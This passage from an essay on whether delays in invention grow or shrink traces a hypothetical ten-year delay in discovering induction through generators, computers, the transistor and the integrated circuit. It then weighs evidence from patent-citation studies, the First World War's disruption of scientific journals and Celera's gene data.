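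The second property fails when inputs decay before they can be used. For example, if trained engineers would lose their skills while waiting for a late material, delaying their training can bring the invention forward. The property can also fail if a late start leads a field to a better design, which is an example of path dependence.

A delay therefore grows only if something outside the chain changes over time regardless of the delay, or if other inputs decay before the late one arrives. Even then, the delay may not grow, because outside changes can also shrink it.

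### Skills, wars and budgets

Suppose that for each year skilled people are kept waiting, it takes *c* years to restore what they have forgotten. A delay of *D* years then becomes *D* × (1 + *c*). If *c* is 0.5, ten years become fifteen. For ten years to become fifty, *c* would have to be 4. The added time is limited, however, because relearning a craft should seldom take longer than developing it did. If the craft took twenty years to develop, losing it completely adds about twenty years, however long the gap was. A delay is therefore multiplied most when it is short but the craft is lost completely. If the last expert retires during a one-year gap, the delay could be 21 years.

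In 1831 few inputs were at risk in this way. Experimenters looking for induction needed batteries, wire, iron and sensitive needles. All of these had other uses, so people would have kept making them and probably improved them. Interest in the problem may have been more fragile. After years of failed experiments, some physicists might have turned to other subjects, and it could have taken time to bring them back.

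A war can lengthen a delay because it starts on the same date whether or not a field is late, but this effect can be temporary. Suppose a field is one year behind when a war stops all its work from the start of 1940 to the end of 1945. An invention due in the middle of 1939 still needs six months of work when the war begins, so it arrives in the middle of 1946, seven years late. But an invention due in 1950 arrives in 1951, only one year late, because the war would have stopped the field for six years even without the earlier delay. Only inventions due in the last year before the war lose more than a year. The war would make the delay permanently longer only if it did lasting damage to the late field that a punctual field would have escaped.

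A war can also act as a window by providing money. Mokyr cites Europe's slow recovery after the First World War, but that resulted from the war itself and not from being late for it. Showing that a war made an earlier delay grow would require comparing a field that was ready for the war with a similar field that was not.

Funding cycles are harder to classify, because a boom may come from outside the field or from the field's own results. If low interest rates make investors generous, the timing of the boom doesn't depend on the field, and a late field can miss it. But if investors are responding to a demonstration of a working device, a year's delay in the demonstration delays the boom by a year. Similarly, when a field loses its funding because it promised too much, a later start usually delays both the promises and the loss of funding. Many cycles have both kinds of cause, as when a field's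 success attracts money that is available only because the economy is doing well. In these cycles, only the part that depends on the wider economy can make the delay grow.

### Catching up

A project's outside inputs can also improve while it waits. Suppose a team needs a calculation that would take ten years on today's computers, and that computers double in speed every two years. If the team starts now and moves to each faster machine as soon as it appears, it finishes in about 4.3 years. If it starts two years late, it finishes about 4.9 years from now. The two-year delay in starting makes the team finish only about seven months later, because the years it missed were those with the slowest computers.

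The team can catch up only because other people improve the computers. If the delay had also affected the computer industry, as it would in Ord's uniform shift of all progress, the faster machines and the result would both have come two years late. When only some fields move ahead, Ord expects the others to hold them back. By the same reasoning, when only one field falls behind, the others can help it catch up, unless their own progress depended on it.

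If nobody had discovered induction until 1841, ten years after Faraday did, the effect on later technology would have depended on how much other nineteenth-century progress needed induction. Railways, machine tools and chemistry did not need it. Neither did telegraphs that sent a battery's current past a magnetic needle, which relied only on Oersted's discovery of 1820. Inventors could still have built these telegraphs in the late 1830s, and the new companies would have strung wires and trained electricians. Whoever discovered induction in 1841 would then have had better batteries than Faraday had, more colleagues who understood circuits, and an industry ready to use the discovery.

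## Electromagnetism, computing and the transistor, link by link

Better batteries and a telegraph industry would have helped the people who took up induction in the 1840s. How much of the ten years they could have recovered before 2026 depends on the later links. For each link we need to know whether it was a gate, who else was close, how much slack it had, and whether it depended on a window. The rivals are the easiest part to establish:

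| Step | Who made it | Nearest independent rival |
|---|---|---|
| A current moves a compass needle | Oersted, 1820 | None with a complete circuit |
| Induction | Faraday, 1831 | Henry, 1832 |
| Light as an electromagnetic wave | Maxwell, 1865 | Ludvig Lorenz, 1867 |
| Radio waves | Hertz, 1887–88 | Oliver Lodge, 1888 |
| Amplifying tube | Lee de Forest, 1906 | Robert von Lieben, 1906 |
| Theory of computation | Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, 1936 | Emil Post, 1936 |
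| Large electronic computing machine | Colossus, early 1944 | ENIAC, late 1945 |
| Transistor | Bell Labs, December 1947 | Mataré and Welker, June 1948 |
| Integrated circuit | Jack Kilby, 1958 | Robert Noyce, 1959 |

The gaps for Colossus and the transistor are the best guide to how long a replacement would have taken, because rivals kept working without knowing that anyone had succeeded. The British government hid Colossus for decades, and Bell Labs hid the transistor for six months.

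### From the compass needle to the vacuum tube

Oersted's discovery in 1820 came after the most puzzling wait of all these steps. Alessandro Volta announced the battery in 1800, and from then on anyone with a battery, a wire and a compass could have seen the needle move. Gian Domenico Romagnosi, an Italian lawyer, reported in 1802 that a battery had disturbed a needle, but he seems not to have had a complete circuit, and few people noticed his report. Most physicists thought electricity and magnetism were unrelated, so hardly anyone was looking for a connection. Without Oersted, the discovery might well have taken another five or ten years, so 1820 is a more promising place than 1831 to look for a long delay.

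Even so, Oersted's discovery may not have been strictly necessary for the discovery of induction. In 1824 the French physicist François Arago noticed that a swinging compass needle comes to rest sooner above a copper plate. He then found that a spinning copper disc drags a needle round with it. Both effects come from currents that the motion induces in the copper, and neither experiment needs a battery. Physicists in several countries, including Charles Babbage, repeated Arago's experiment without working out the cause. André-Marie Ampère had also seen signs of an induced current in a copper ring in 1822 but attached little importance to them. So by 1831 several people had produced induction without recognising it. Since Henry was also close to discovering it, one to three years is a reasonable estimate of how much later the discovery would have come without Faraday.

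The decades between the discovery of induction and practical generators are the best test of slack in this part of the chain. Hippolyte Pixii, a Paris instrument maker, built a hand-cranked generator in 1832. A Birmingham firm was electroplating with a larger one in the 1840s, and by 1858 a generator was powering an arc lamp in an English lighthouse. These machines used permanent magnets, which were heavy and weak. In the winter of 1866–67, Werner Siemens, Charles Wheatstone and Samuel Varley each announced a generator that fed some of its own current to electromagnets, which made it far more powerful for its weight. Zénobe Gramme was selling an improved version in the 1870s, and Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882.

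Electromagnets dated from 1825, so in hindsight somebody could have combined them with Pixii's machine in the 1830s. The three inventors took the same step within months of each other, so something they had in common probably prompted it, perhaps an 1866 paper by Henry Wilde, who had used a small permanent-magnet generator to power the electromagnets of a large one. Wilde was building on thirty years of generator design, and he might have been delayed if that work had started only in 1841. But the three inventors also had instruments and units of measurement developed by telegraph engineers, and customers who wanted arc lamps, none of which depended much on generators.

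A delay of two to seven years in the improved generator therefore seems more likely than no delay or the full ten years. Some delay is likely because engineers had learned useful things from three decades of building generators, but it would probably be shorter than ten years because they had also at times been waiting for customers or for better instruments.

The theoretical branch also had some slack. Maxwell began working on Faraday's ideas in the mid-1850s, about fourteen years after our imaginary discovery of 1841. Hertz's experiments came two decades after Maxwell's theory of 1865, although they used a spark gap and a high-voltage coil of a kind that laboratories had owned since the 1850s. In 1879 David Hughes picked up signals from a spark transmitter several hundred yards away, but leading members of the Royal Society persuaded him that this was ordinary induction, and he didn't publish.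 Hughes had not been testing Maxwell's theory, so radio could probably have begun without the theory, though engineers would have understood radio less well.

Inventors developed the vacuum tube for both radio and telephony. John Ambrose Fleming made the first one in 1904 as a radio detector, using an effect that Edison had noticed in light bulbs. Von Lieben, in Vienna, and AT&T both wanted an amplifier for telephone lines, and by 1915 AT&T was using tubes on a line across the United States. If radio had come late, telephone companies would still have paid for amplifiers.

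The case that induction was a gate is much stronger. Light bulbs needed cheap electric power, which depended on induction because no available battery could have supplied a city. The transformers needed for long-distance telephones and the high-voltage coils used in physics laboratories also depended on induction.

### Computers without electronics

Computing began separately from electromagnetism. Babbage designed two calculating engines, described in Prospect's *The Creator*, but completed neither. The Difference Engine of the 1820s was a calculator. The later Analytical Engine would have followed a program on punched cards and done the arithmetic with wheels and cogs.

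Babbage's difficulties in building his engines were mostly with money and people rather than with Victorian metalworking. In 1991 the Science Museum in London finished the calculating part of a difference engine to one of his designs, using parts no more precise than workshops of his time could make. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, had a working machine of their own design by 1853. Babbage quarrelled with his chief engineer, and the British government spent about £17,000 on his first engine before giving up in 1842. After that, nobody would pay for his Analytical Engine. It would have been slow in any case, since Babbage expected it to take three minutes to multiply two twenty-digit numbers.

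The idea of a programmable computer could therefore have arrived roughly a century later without delaying the computers of the 1940s. If Babbage had conceived it ten years later, probably nothing would have changed in that decade. Progress was held up by the lack of a faster switch and of a customer with enough arithmetic to do.

### Whether engineers needed Turing

In 1936 Church, Turing and Post each defined what a person or machine can calculate by following fixed rules. Post imagined a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases them, which is almost the same as Turing's machine with its tape. If Turing had not published, mathematicians would have had an equivalent definition within months. But Turing also described a *universal* machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it.

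Historians disagree about whether computer builders needed Turing's idea of a universal machine. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, trace the stored-program computer to it. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory, so it can change task without rewiring, while operators of Colossus and ENIAC had to reset switches and move cables for each new task. Copeland and Proudfoot note that von Neumann had learned of the universal machine before the war. So had Max Newman, the mathematician whose codebreaking section used Colossus. Newman later founded the laboratory in Manchester where the first stored-program computer ran on 21 June 1948. Turing finished a detailed computer design at the end of 1945, with circuit diagrams, sample programs and a cost estimate.

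But Haigh (2013) reports in *Actually, Turing Didn't Invent the Computer* that few people in the 1940s realized that Turing's work was relevant to real computers. The groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and the University of Pennsylvania all started building computers without knowing of it. Von Neumann knew it well. In lectures he wrote in 1945, he explained the universal machine clearly, and added that the comparison with a real computer fails because nobody can wait forever for an answer. Yet he did not use Turing's work in his design for EDVAC, ENIAC's successor, or in his letters and speeches asking for support. Calvin Mooers, who was working on a computer for the US Navy, ordered a copy of Turing's paper after hearing von Neumann discuss it in October 1945, but never mentioned reading it in his notebooks.

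Some of Copeland and Proudfoot's evidence also counts against a strict dependence. Newman showed Turing's paper to Thomas Flowers, the engineer building Colossus. Flowers did not follow up the idea of storing instructions, and Colossus worked without it.

Engineers also had a practical reason to store programs in memory, because paper tape couldn't deliver instructions fast enough for a machine that adds thousands of numbers a second. Presper Eckert, ENIAC's chief engineer, was already writing about instructions on magnetic discs early in 1944. Turing may well have helped produce the stored-program computer, especially in Britain, but without him it would probably have arrived no more than a year or two later.

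### Relays and tubes

Many people built early computers independently. Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, credit the German engineer Konrad Zuse with the first working general-purpose computer under program control, the Z3 of 1941. It used relays, switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Zuse's first machine, which he built in his parents' living room in Berlin, was purely mechanical and never worked properly. His second, built partly from used telephone relays, also failed to work properly. In the United States, Howard Aiken and IBM built a giant relay computer for Harvard. John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, built a small electronic computer with about 300 tubes between 1939 and 1942, but it never ran reliably.

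Relays wear out and switch slowly, so computer builders moved to tubes. Engineers had known since about 1919 how to connect two tubes to store one binary digit, and physicists were counting particles with electronic circuits by the early 1930s. Yet few people believed that a machine with thousands of tubes could run for long without a failure. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, Flowers thought he might have been the only person in Britain who realised it was possible. He had learned this from research on telephone equipment before the war.

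About twenty years therefore passed between the basic circuit and Colossus. If tubes and their circuits had come ten years later, the basic circuit would have appeared around 1929. That would still have been early enough for a computer in the 1940s, but it would have left much less time for the particle counters and the telephone research. This link probably had several years of slack, but perhaps not ten.

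ENIAC's builders didn't need to know about Colossus, which came less than two years earlier. Without either, one of the many other groups would probably have had a large electronic machine by about 1950.

### Three million years of arithmetic

The War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946) reports that ENIAC had 18,000 tubes, at a time when an ordinary radio had ten and the largest radar set had 400. The machine weighed 30 tons and used 150 kilowatts, more than half of it to heat the tubes. It could do 5,000 additions a second.

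To see how far this was from modern AI, consider AlexNet, the neural network that won the image-recognition contest of 2012. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, give or take a factor of two. A rough count agrees. Processing one image took about 1.4 billion additions and multiplications, and learning from it took about twice as many again. The researchers used 1.2 million images and went through them about 90 times:

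1.4 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷

At 5,000 operations a second, 5 × 10¹⁷ operations take 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 3.2 million years. This estimate is too low, because ENIAC could do only 360 multiplications a second, according to the American Physical Society. If half the operations were multiplications, the training would take about 24 million years.

Better methods would have helped, but not nearly enough. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* found that later researchers could match AlexNet with 44 times less calculation. That would cut 3.2 million years to about 72,000, or 24 million to about half a million.

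More machines would not have helped much either. Three million ENIACs could have shared the additions and finished in about a year, but they would have used about 475 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States today. Just storing AlexNet's 60 million adjustable numbers would also have taken about three million ENIACs, because each could hold only twenty calculated numbers at a time.

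Tubes would also have improved. By the late 1950s the US Air Force's air-defence computers could carry out about 75,000 instructions a second, which made them fifteen times as fast as ENIAC. But each installation had roughly 50,000 tubes and used up to three megawatts, twenty times as much power as ENIAC. The graphics chips that trained AlexNet in less than a week cost about $500 each, and each could do some 300 million times as many operations a second as ENIAC. Modern AI required switches small, fast and cheap enough to use billions of them together.

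### Why the transistor waited until 1947

The study of semiconductors, the materials used to make such switches, owed little to induction at first. *History of Semiconductor Research*, a 1955 Bell Labs survey, traces the field to Faraday's discovery in 1833 that the resistance of silver sulfide falls as it gets hotter, whereas the resistance of metals rises.

In 1926, Lilienfeld sought to patent an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a layer of copper sulfide, according to the Computer History Museum's *Field Effect Semiconductor Device Concepts Patented*. Engineers now call this design a field-effect transistor. Oskar Heil patented a similar device in the 1930s. No record proves that either man built a working one. In 1938, Robert Pohl and Rudolf Hilsch reported amplification in a crystal of potassium bromide, but only for signals that changed about once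 a second.

Lilienfeld lacked a theory of how semiconductors conduct. Between 1928 and 1931, Felix Bloch and Alan Wilson used quantum mechanics to show that electrons in a crystal can have energies only within certain ranges, called bands. In a semiconductor, a narrow gap separates a full band from an empty one, so a few foreign atoms can greatly change how well the crystal conducts. Riordan writes that scientists in the 1930s commonly mistook silicon and germanium for metals because their samples were so impure.

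Band theory came sixteen years before the transistor. It depended on earlier work with electrons, which physicists had discovered using tubes powered by induction coils, so a delay in discovering induction could have delayed the transistor through physics as well as through electronics. If band theory had come ten years later, in 1941, it would still have preceded the transistor, but not by much. The theory of how a metal point and a semiconductor pass current in one direction dates from the late 1930s, so a shorter delay would have put it after the transistor.

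The material came from work on radar. Radar needed very short waves to detect small targets, and these vary too rapidly for ordinary tubes. *The Transistor, Part 2* (2018) explains that the gap between a tube's electrodes stores charge, which makes the circuit fail at high frequencies. Engineers in several places independently returned to the "cat's whisker" of early radio sets, a fine wire pressed against a crystal. Making good ones required purer crystals than anyone had needed before.

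At Purdue University in Indiana, Karl Lark-Horovitz took on this problem in March 1942 with a few professors and about a dozen students. None of them had worked on semiconductors, according to Bray's *A Case Study in Serendipity* (1997). By the end of the war they had learned to purify germanium, add chosen impurities to it, and make crystal rectifiers that withstood more than 100 volts.

At Bell Labs, William Shockley's field-effect device of 1945 produced an effect about 1,500 times weaker than he expected. In 1946 John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface of the crystal were shielding its interior, and he and Walter Brattain looked for ways around the shielding. On 8 December 1947 they replaced silicon with a piece of Purdue-type germanium and measured a power gain of 330 (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997). But their device used a drop of liquid and responded too slowly to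 be useful.

The breakthrough came by accident. Brattain had put a gold ring on the germanium, on top of what he thought was an insulating layer, and damaged the ring with a spark. He carried on anyway and touched a metal point to the surface just outside the ring. A positive voltage on the gold increased the current through the point, the opposite of what he had expected. Bardeen realised that the gold must be touching the germanium and feeding positive charges into it. Two metal points close together on bare germanium had the same effect, and this arrangement was the first transistor.

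### How soon someone else would have had one

Herbert Mataré came close to the same discovery in Germany during the war. While trying to cancel noise in radar receivers, he pressed two metal points against one crystal and noticed that the voltage on one sometimes affected the current through the other. He had no time to pursue it. In 1945 the advancing Russian army forced his group to abandon its laboratory, and the group burned its notes. After the war he and Heinrich Welker made germanium rectifiers in a house outside Paris. Mataré estimated that he first saw amplification there in early 1948. With larger, purer crystals from Welker, he was getting it consistently by June, six months after Bell Labs.

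PBS's *Karl Lark-Horovitz* names Lark-Horovitz as the person most likely to have beaten Bell Labs to the transistor. Bray, a student in his group at Purdue, found that the resistance near a metal point on germanium was 10 to 100 times lower than it should have been. The point was injecting charges, as it does in a transistor, but nobody at Purdue understood this. Bardeen understood it, and he and Brattain worried that Purdue would publish first. Bray thinks that Purdue's chances were poor. The group was not looking for an amplifier, and it had nearly dissolved by 1947.

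These rivals suggest that, once purified germanium was available, the replacement time was between six months and three years, most likely about a year. The six-month estimate is based on the Paris device. Riordan is confident that it was invented independently, but part of his chronology comes from what Mataré remembered more than half a century later, and he calls the historical record sketchy.

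The upper figure allows for the time people might have needed to notice the Paris transistor. Mataré and Welker invited the French minister who was paying for their research to see their working amplifier, but he did not come until after the news from Bell Labs. Without that news, the Paris transistor might have attracted little attention for a while. But a group at Bell Labs was looking for such a device and would surely have recognised one in a French journal. That group might also have succeeded without Brattain's spark, since it already had a slow amplifier and was trying to make it faster.

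### The integrated circuit, and other kinds of switch

The first transistors were awkward to make, and the industry abandoned them within a decade. Shockley was upset at not being one of the inventors, and within a month he had designed a better kind, without the delicate metal points. But he thought growing single crystals was unnecessary and discouraged colleagues who wanted to try. Nobody built a transistor to his design until 1950, and Bray blames Shockley for at least part of this delay. If Bray is right, a company that started a year late could have made up the year by taking crystal growth more seriously.

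Transistors made computers smaller, but people still had to connect them by hand. American Heritage's *Tech High and Higher* illustrates the problem with the number of connections needed to link every transistor to every other. For *n* transistors it is

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

If every transistor were connected to every other, six transistors would need 15 connections and a thousand would need 499,500. Real circuits need far fewer, because most transistors connect to only a few others. Wiring still limited how large a computer anyone could afford, and the integrated circuit solved this by forming the transistors and their connections together on one piece of material.

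Kilby at Texas Instruments and Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor arrived at the integrated circuit within months of each other, and the British engineer Geoffrey Dummer had proposed the idea in 1952. The manufacturing methods took longer to develop. In the eleven years after the transistor, engineers learned to grow single crystals, make transistors from silicon, introduce impurities as a gas, and use a layer of oxide as a stencil. Each step built on work with earlier transistors, so a transistor that came ten years late would probably have delayed the integrated circuit by nearly as much, unless more people or money had gone into the later work.

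Other switches were available in the 1950s. In 1954 Eiichi Goto, a student in Tokyo, invented the parametron, a cheap, reliable switch that used small magnetic rings. Japanese companies built several computers with it. An American company sold a computer that did most of its logic with magnetic amplifiers. At MIT, Dudley Buck worked on the cryotron, a superconducting switch that had to be kept in liquid helium. In the early 1960s Kenneth Shoulders proposed making microscopic vacuum tubes by the million.

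Parametrons were no faster than ENIAC's tubes, and magnetic devices were generally hard to speed up or shrink. The cryotron and the microscopic tube are more serious candidates, because manufacturers might have made either in large numbers from thin films. Companies lost interest in both devices once silicon was doing so well, so the devices' failure to compete is weak evidence about what they could have become. But nobody has shown that either could have provided the billions of cheap, fast switches that modern AI needs.

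The transistor, counting every kind, is therefore the strongest gate in the chain. Bell's 1947 device was not a gate on its own. AI chips use field-effect transistors, which are closer to Lilienfeld's idea than to Bell's device. Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng first made these successfully in oxide-covered silicon around 1960. Engineers learned much of what they needed for this from earlier types of transistor, but transistor development could have begun in more than one way.

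### The case for war as a window

War is the best candidate for a window in the history of computing, because it led governments to suddenly fund electronics at times unrelated to how advanced the technology was. History of Computer Communications' *Preconditions* describes the computer of 1939 as a theory, a few large calculators and some unconnected research projects. By 1945 there was a working machine and a community of people who wanted to build better ones. IBM and other office-machine makers had contributed surprisingly little. It is hard to imagine anyone buying a 30-ton machine with 18,000 tubes in peacetime.

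Military funding continued after 1945. *Military Roots*, a history of how American computers began, stresses that the armed services paid for most of the machines' postwar development. In the 1950s the US Air Force spent billions of dollars on its computerised air-defence network. The American government bought essentially all the integrated circuits sold in 1962, when they cost about $50 each, and still bought more than a third in 1968, when the price had fallen below $3. Without a customer willing to pay the early price, manufacturers might have taken much longer to learn how to make the circuits cheaply.

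### The case against

The Second World War also interrupted work on transistors and computers. Bell Labs began looking for a semiconductor amplifier in 1936, moved the researchers to other projects from 1939, and resumed only in 1945. IEEE-USA InSight concludes that the war delayed the invention of the transistor, but finds the effect on the commercial product harder to judge because military orders later helped make transistors cheap. Atanasoff left Iowa in 1942 with his computer unfinished. Hardly anyone could learn from Colossus because it stayed secret until the 1970s. In the passage that Cafe Hayek reprints, Matt Ridley suggests that computers might have developed faster in peacetime, with teams free to share ideas and try other uses.

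The war both hindered and helped Zuse. The German army drafted him in 1939, but an aircraft company that needed a statistician got him released in less than a year. He went back to his computers at night and at weekends, and later the company and a state aeronautical institute supported them. Historians' figures for the institute's share range from 50,000 to 250,000 Reichsmarks. By then Zuse had his own firm with about twenty employees, but bombing forced it to move three or four times.

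The war interrupted Bell Labs' work toward the transistor for years, but it also produced purer crystals. Bardeen considered the wartime advances essential, though peacetime industry had reasons to purify semiconductors too. Russell Ohl of Bell Labs was studying silicon for short-wave radio before the United States entered the war, and by 1940 he had found a crystal with the kind of internal junction that later transistors used. Once they had funding, beginners at Purdue needed only about three years to produce good germanium. If Bell Labs had kept its researchers on the problem after 1939, it might have had a transistor in the early 1940s, or it might have struggled with impure crystals into the 1950s. The transistor's actual date falls near the middle of that range, so the war could have either sped up or delayed its invention.

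Computers are a clearer case, because the military provided so much of the early money. But Aiken and IBM had already produced detailed circuit drawings for the Harvard machine in 1939, and businesses soon wanted computers as well. In 1951 J. Lyons, a British chain of tea shops, began running office work on a computer it had built itself, although its engineers borrowed the design from a university machine that descended from the wartime projects. A peacetime start might have delayed electronic computers by five or ten years, but probably not by fifty.

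### Arriving ten years late

Even if wartime money was essential, a late technology would have lost much time only if nothing replaced that money. The Cold War began almost as soon as the Second World War ended. A transistor that came ten years late would have appeared in 1957, the year the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the United States greatly increased its spending on missiles and space. Businesses would have bought transistors too. IBM was selling a tube computer, the 650, and eventually made about 2,000 of them. Their owners would have wanted a smaller machine that needed less power and fewer repairs.

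A delay to all of electronics, and not only the transistor, would have been harder to recover from. Short-wave radar would have arrived in about 1950, too late for the Second World War, and its absence might have changed the course of the war. There would have been no wartime programme to purify germanium, and far fewer engineers with radar experience afterwards. But in the 1950s both superpowers would still have wanted radar and computers to detect bombers and design nuclear weapons.

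Suppose that a ten-year delay had a one-in-four chance of missing the best-funded years, and that missing them added another eight years. The expected delay would be 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 12 years, or 1.2 times the original delay. The transistor would have missed the Cold War altogether only if it had arrived around 1990 or later, which would itself be a delay of more than forty years.

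## What patent records and interrupted research show

The one-in-four chance that a late transistor would have missed its best-funded years is a guess, because there has been only one transistor industry to observe. Researchers can use patents and scientific papers to compare many fields. If delays tend to grow, a field that loses access to the work it builds on should keep falling further behind even after it regains that access.

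### A map made of citations

Patents cite earlier patents, so their citations give a rough record of which fields build on which. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) used this record to predict where invention would speed up. It covered 1.8 million American patents from 1975 to 2004, which the patent office sorts into 36 broad fields and 484 narrower classes. For each pair of fields, it measured how often one field cited a typical patent from the other at each patent age from one to ten years.

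They measured these rates on patents from before 1995. They then predicted how many patents each field would produce in each year *t* from 1995 to 2004:

*E*(*t*) = Σ *c*(*k*, *a*) × *P*(*k*, *t* − *a*)

Here *P*(*k*, *t* − *a*) is the number of patents that upstream field *k* produced *a* years earlier, and *c*(*k*, *a*) is the number of times the downstream field usually cites each of them at that age. The sum covers every other field and every age from one to ten years. For example, suppose an upstream field produced 1,000 patents in 1990, and the downstream field usually cites such patents 0.05 times each when they are seven years old. Those patents add 50 to the prediction for 1997.

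The main calculation leaves out citations within a field, even though most citations are of this kind, because a field's past and future patents can rise together for many reasons besides the influence of one on the other, such as growing government funding.

Expected patenting accounted for 55% of the variation in actual patenting. A field with 10% more expected patents had about 8% more actual ones, or 9% if citations within the field were included. The 55% is partly due to large fields tending to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each field only with its own average and removed changes common to all fields, the share explained fell to 14%. In that comparison, a 10% rise in expected patenting went with a rise in actual patenting of more than 8% in the broad fields, but only 3–4% in the narrower classes.

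From 1975 to 1984, the broad field of coatings produced patents at a similar rate to nuclear and X-ray technology. About a quarter of nuclear and X-ray patents' citations to other fields went to electrical measuring and testing, while a similar share of coatings patents' went to miscellaneous chemistry. Over the next ten years, patenting grew much less in electrical measuring and testing than in miscellaneous chemistry. After 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as much as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

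The effect was strong only between closely linked patent classes. A 10% rise in expected patenting in the ten classes that a class cited most was associated with about 3% more patents in that class. Beyond those ten, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) tried to predict the growth rate of the number of patents in a field. This is harder than predicting the number itself, which changes slowly. Their data contain nearly ten million American patents from 1836 to 2017, in about 650 fields. Their map of citation links between fields begins only in 1947, because earlier patents have poor records of what they cited.

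Fields grew faster when the fields they cited grew faster. This correlation vanished when the researchers redirected the citations at random. They then fitted a model to the years up to 2002 and forecast patenting for each year from 2003 to 2017. Its average error was about 20 percentage points smaller than that of forecasts based only on each field's own past (for example, 40% instead of 60%). The improvement was 28 points when the model also used the cited fields' actual growth after 2002, which a real forecaster could not have known. Without that information, the model was significantly better than the forecasts based only on a field's own past in 41% of fields and significantly worse in 18%.

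### Why a good forecast does not measure delay

Linked fields may grow together because something else drives both. A military build-up, for instance, could increase patenting in radar and in electronic components at the same time. Downstream demand could also increase funding for upstream research. Acemoglu and colleagues tested the second possibility by reversing the direction of the links, and found that the upstream fields mattered more. They also used only upstream patents that came before the ones they were predicting. Neither step rules out a common cause that affects the upstream field first. Their results also depend on keeping at least some computer and communications fields in the data, and those fields boomed in the 1990s.

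Both studies cover ordinary invention in established fields. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether large leaps spread in the same way. Pichler and colleagues use a fixed list of fields, so they leave out new ones that emerge. The discovery of induction was a large leap that created new fields, so it could have had effects that would not show up in either study.

Even if the links are causal, they don't measure years. Suppose that a 10% shortfall in one field causes an 8% shortfall in the next, and so on down a chain. After ten links, only about 1% is left. It is tempting to conclude that a ten-year delay would shrink to one year, but this is a mistake. Write *X* for upstream patenting and *Y* for downstream patenting, and suppose that

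*Y* = *c* × *X*^0.8

where *c* is a constant. If the whole history of *X* comes ten years late, the whole history of *Y* also comes ten years late. The shortfall in *Y* is a smaller percentage, but *Y* also grows more slowly than *X*, so it takes just as long to make up. The delay ratio is 1 whatever the exponent, and after any number of links.

The delay shrinks only if something else also helps *Y* to grow. If upstream patenting grows at a rate *g* and the other influences add growth at a rate *h*, then

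delay ratio = 0.8*g* / (0.8*g* + *h*)

With *g* at 5% and *h* at 4%, the ratio is one half. It would exceed 1 if the other influences were making the field shrink. To estimate a delay, we therefore need to know *h* and whether those other influences would also have come late, as well as how strongly the two fields are linked.

The model that Pichler and colleagues use does include an outside influence. In their model, a field *i* gains knowledge *K* at the rate

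d*K*ᵢ/d*t* = *θ*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ^*α* × Π *K*ⱼ^(*β* × *w*ᵢⱼ)

Here *R*ᵢ is the research effort in the field, *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its citations that go to field *j*, and *θ*ᵢ, *α* and *β* are constants. Π means the knowledge terms for all fields are multiplied together. If *β* is 0.9 and every field has 10% more knowledge, each field makes new discoveries about 9% faster. The estimates of *β* range from 0.85 to 0.94.

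That influence is research effort, which in this model grows at a steady rate whatever happens to knowledge. The estimates imply that this growth speeds up discovery by roughly 0.4–1% a year. At that rate, if all research had stopped for ten years in 1831, the delay would have shrunk to between one and a half and four and a half years by 2026. This is only an illustration, because it applies estimates from after 1947 to the nineteenth century, and because real research effort depends partly on earlier success.

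### Journals that arrived 500 days late

A better test of cause and effect is an outside event that suddenly cuts researchers off from earlier work. The First World War did this by dividing scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Allied scientists then excluded their former enemies from many international meetings until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, checked the date stamps on journals at Harvard's library. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s.

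The share of scientists' citations that went to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85%, relative to the share that went to work from their own country. Scientists kept citing the other camp's prewar papers, so they probably left out the newer ones because they had not seen them, rather than because they refused to cite them.

To measure the effect on research, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who had university posts by 1914. They compared fields that had relied on leading research from the enemy camp with fields that had relied on leading research from home. For example, before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the enemy camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists.

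After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about a third compared with the biologists'. In fields like theirs, the chance of writing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination fell almost to zero. The general disruption of the war doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the results were similar when the researchers allowed for fighting and deaths in each country, and when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons.

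Fields that had relied on research from the enemy camp had not caught up by 1930, when the data end. A field working at two thirds of its normal pace from 1915 to 1930 would lose more than five years' work. The journals were never much more than a year late, so a short delay in receiving them seems to have grown into a longer delay in research.

Besides getting journals late, scientists lost most of their international meetings. They held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. The interruption, including the boycott, lasted about twelve years, so a loss of five years' work is less than half its length. But the loss was still growing in 1930, four years after the boycott ended, which is the best evidence in these studies that a setback can outlast its cause. The study covers only people who already had posts by 1914, so it can't show whether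 a younger generation made up the lost ground.

Biochemistry as a whole also may not have fallen five years behind, because German biochemists could still read German journals, and scientists in neutral countries cited foreign work as much as before. If the leaders in a field lose five years but their nearest rivals are only one year behind, the world gets the discovery one year late, provided news of it gets through.

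The comparison could also understate the damage. It leaves out any fall in output that all scientists shared, and average output did fall during the war and the boycott. If every group had lost five years, the study would have found no difference between them, even though science worldwide had been delayed by five years.

### A year of restricted access to a gene

The length of the interruption is known more exactly for some human genes. In 2001 the company Celera published a draft of the human genome, the full sequence of human DNA, competing with the public Human Genome Project. Celera charged companies and universities for its data and required a licence for commercial use. Its control over each gene ended when the public project also sequenced that gene, which had happened for every gene by 2003. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) studied the 1,682 genes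 that Celera had controlled.

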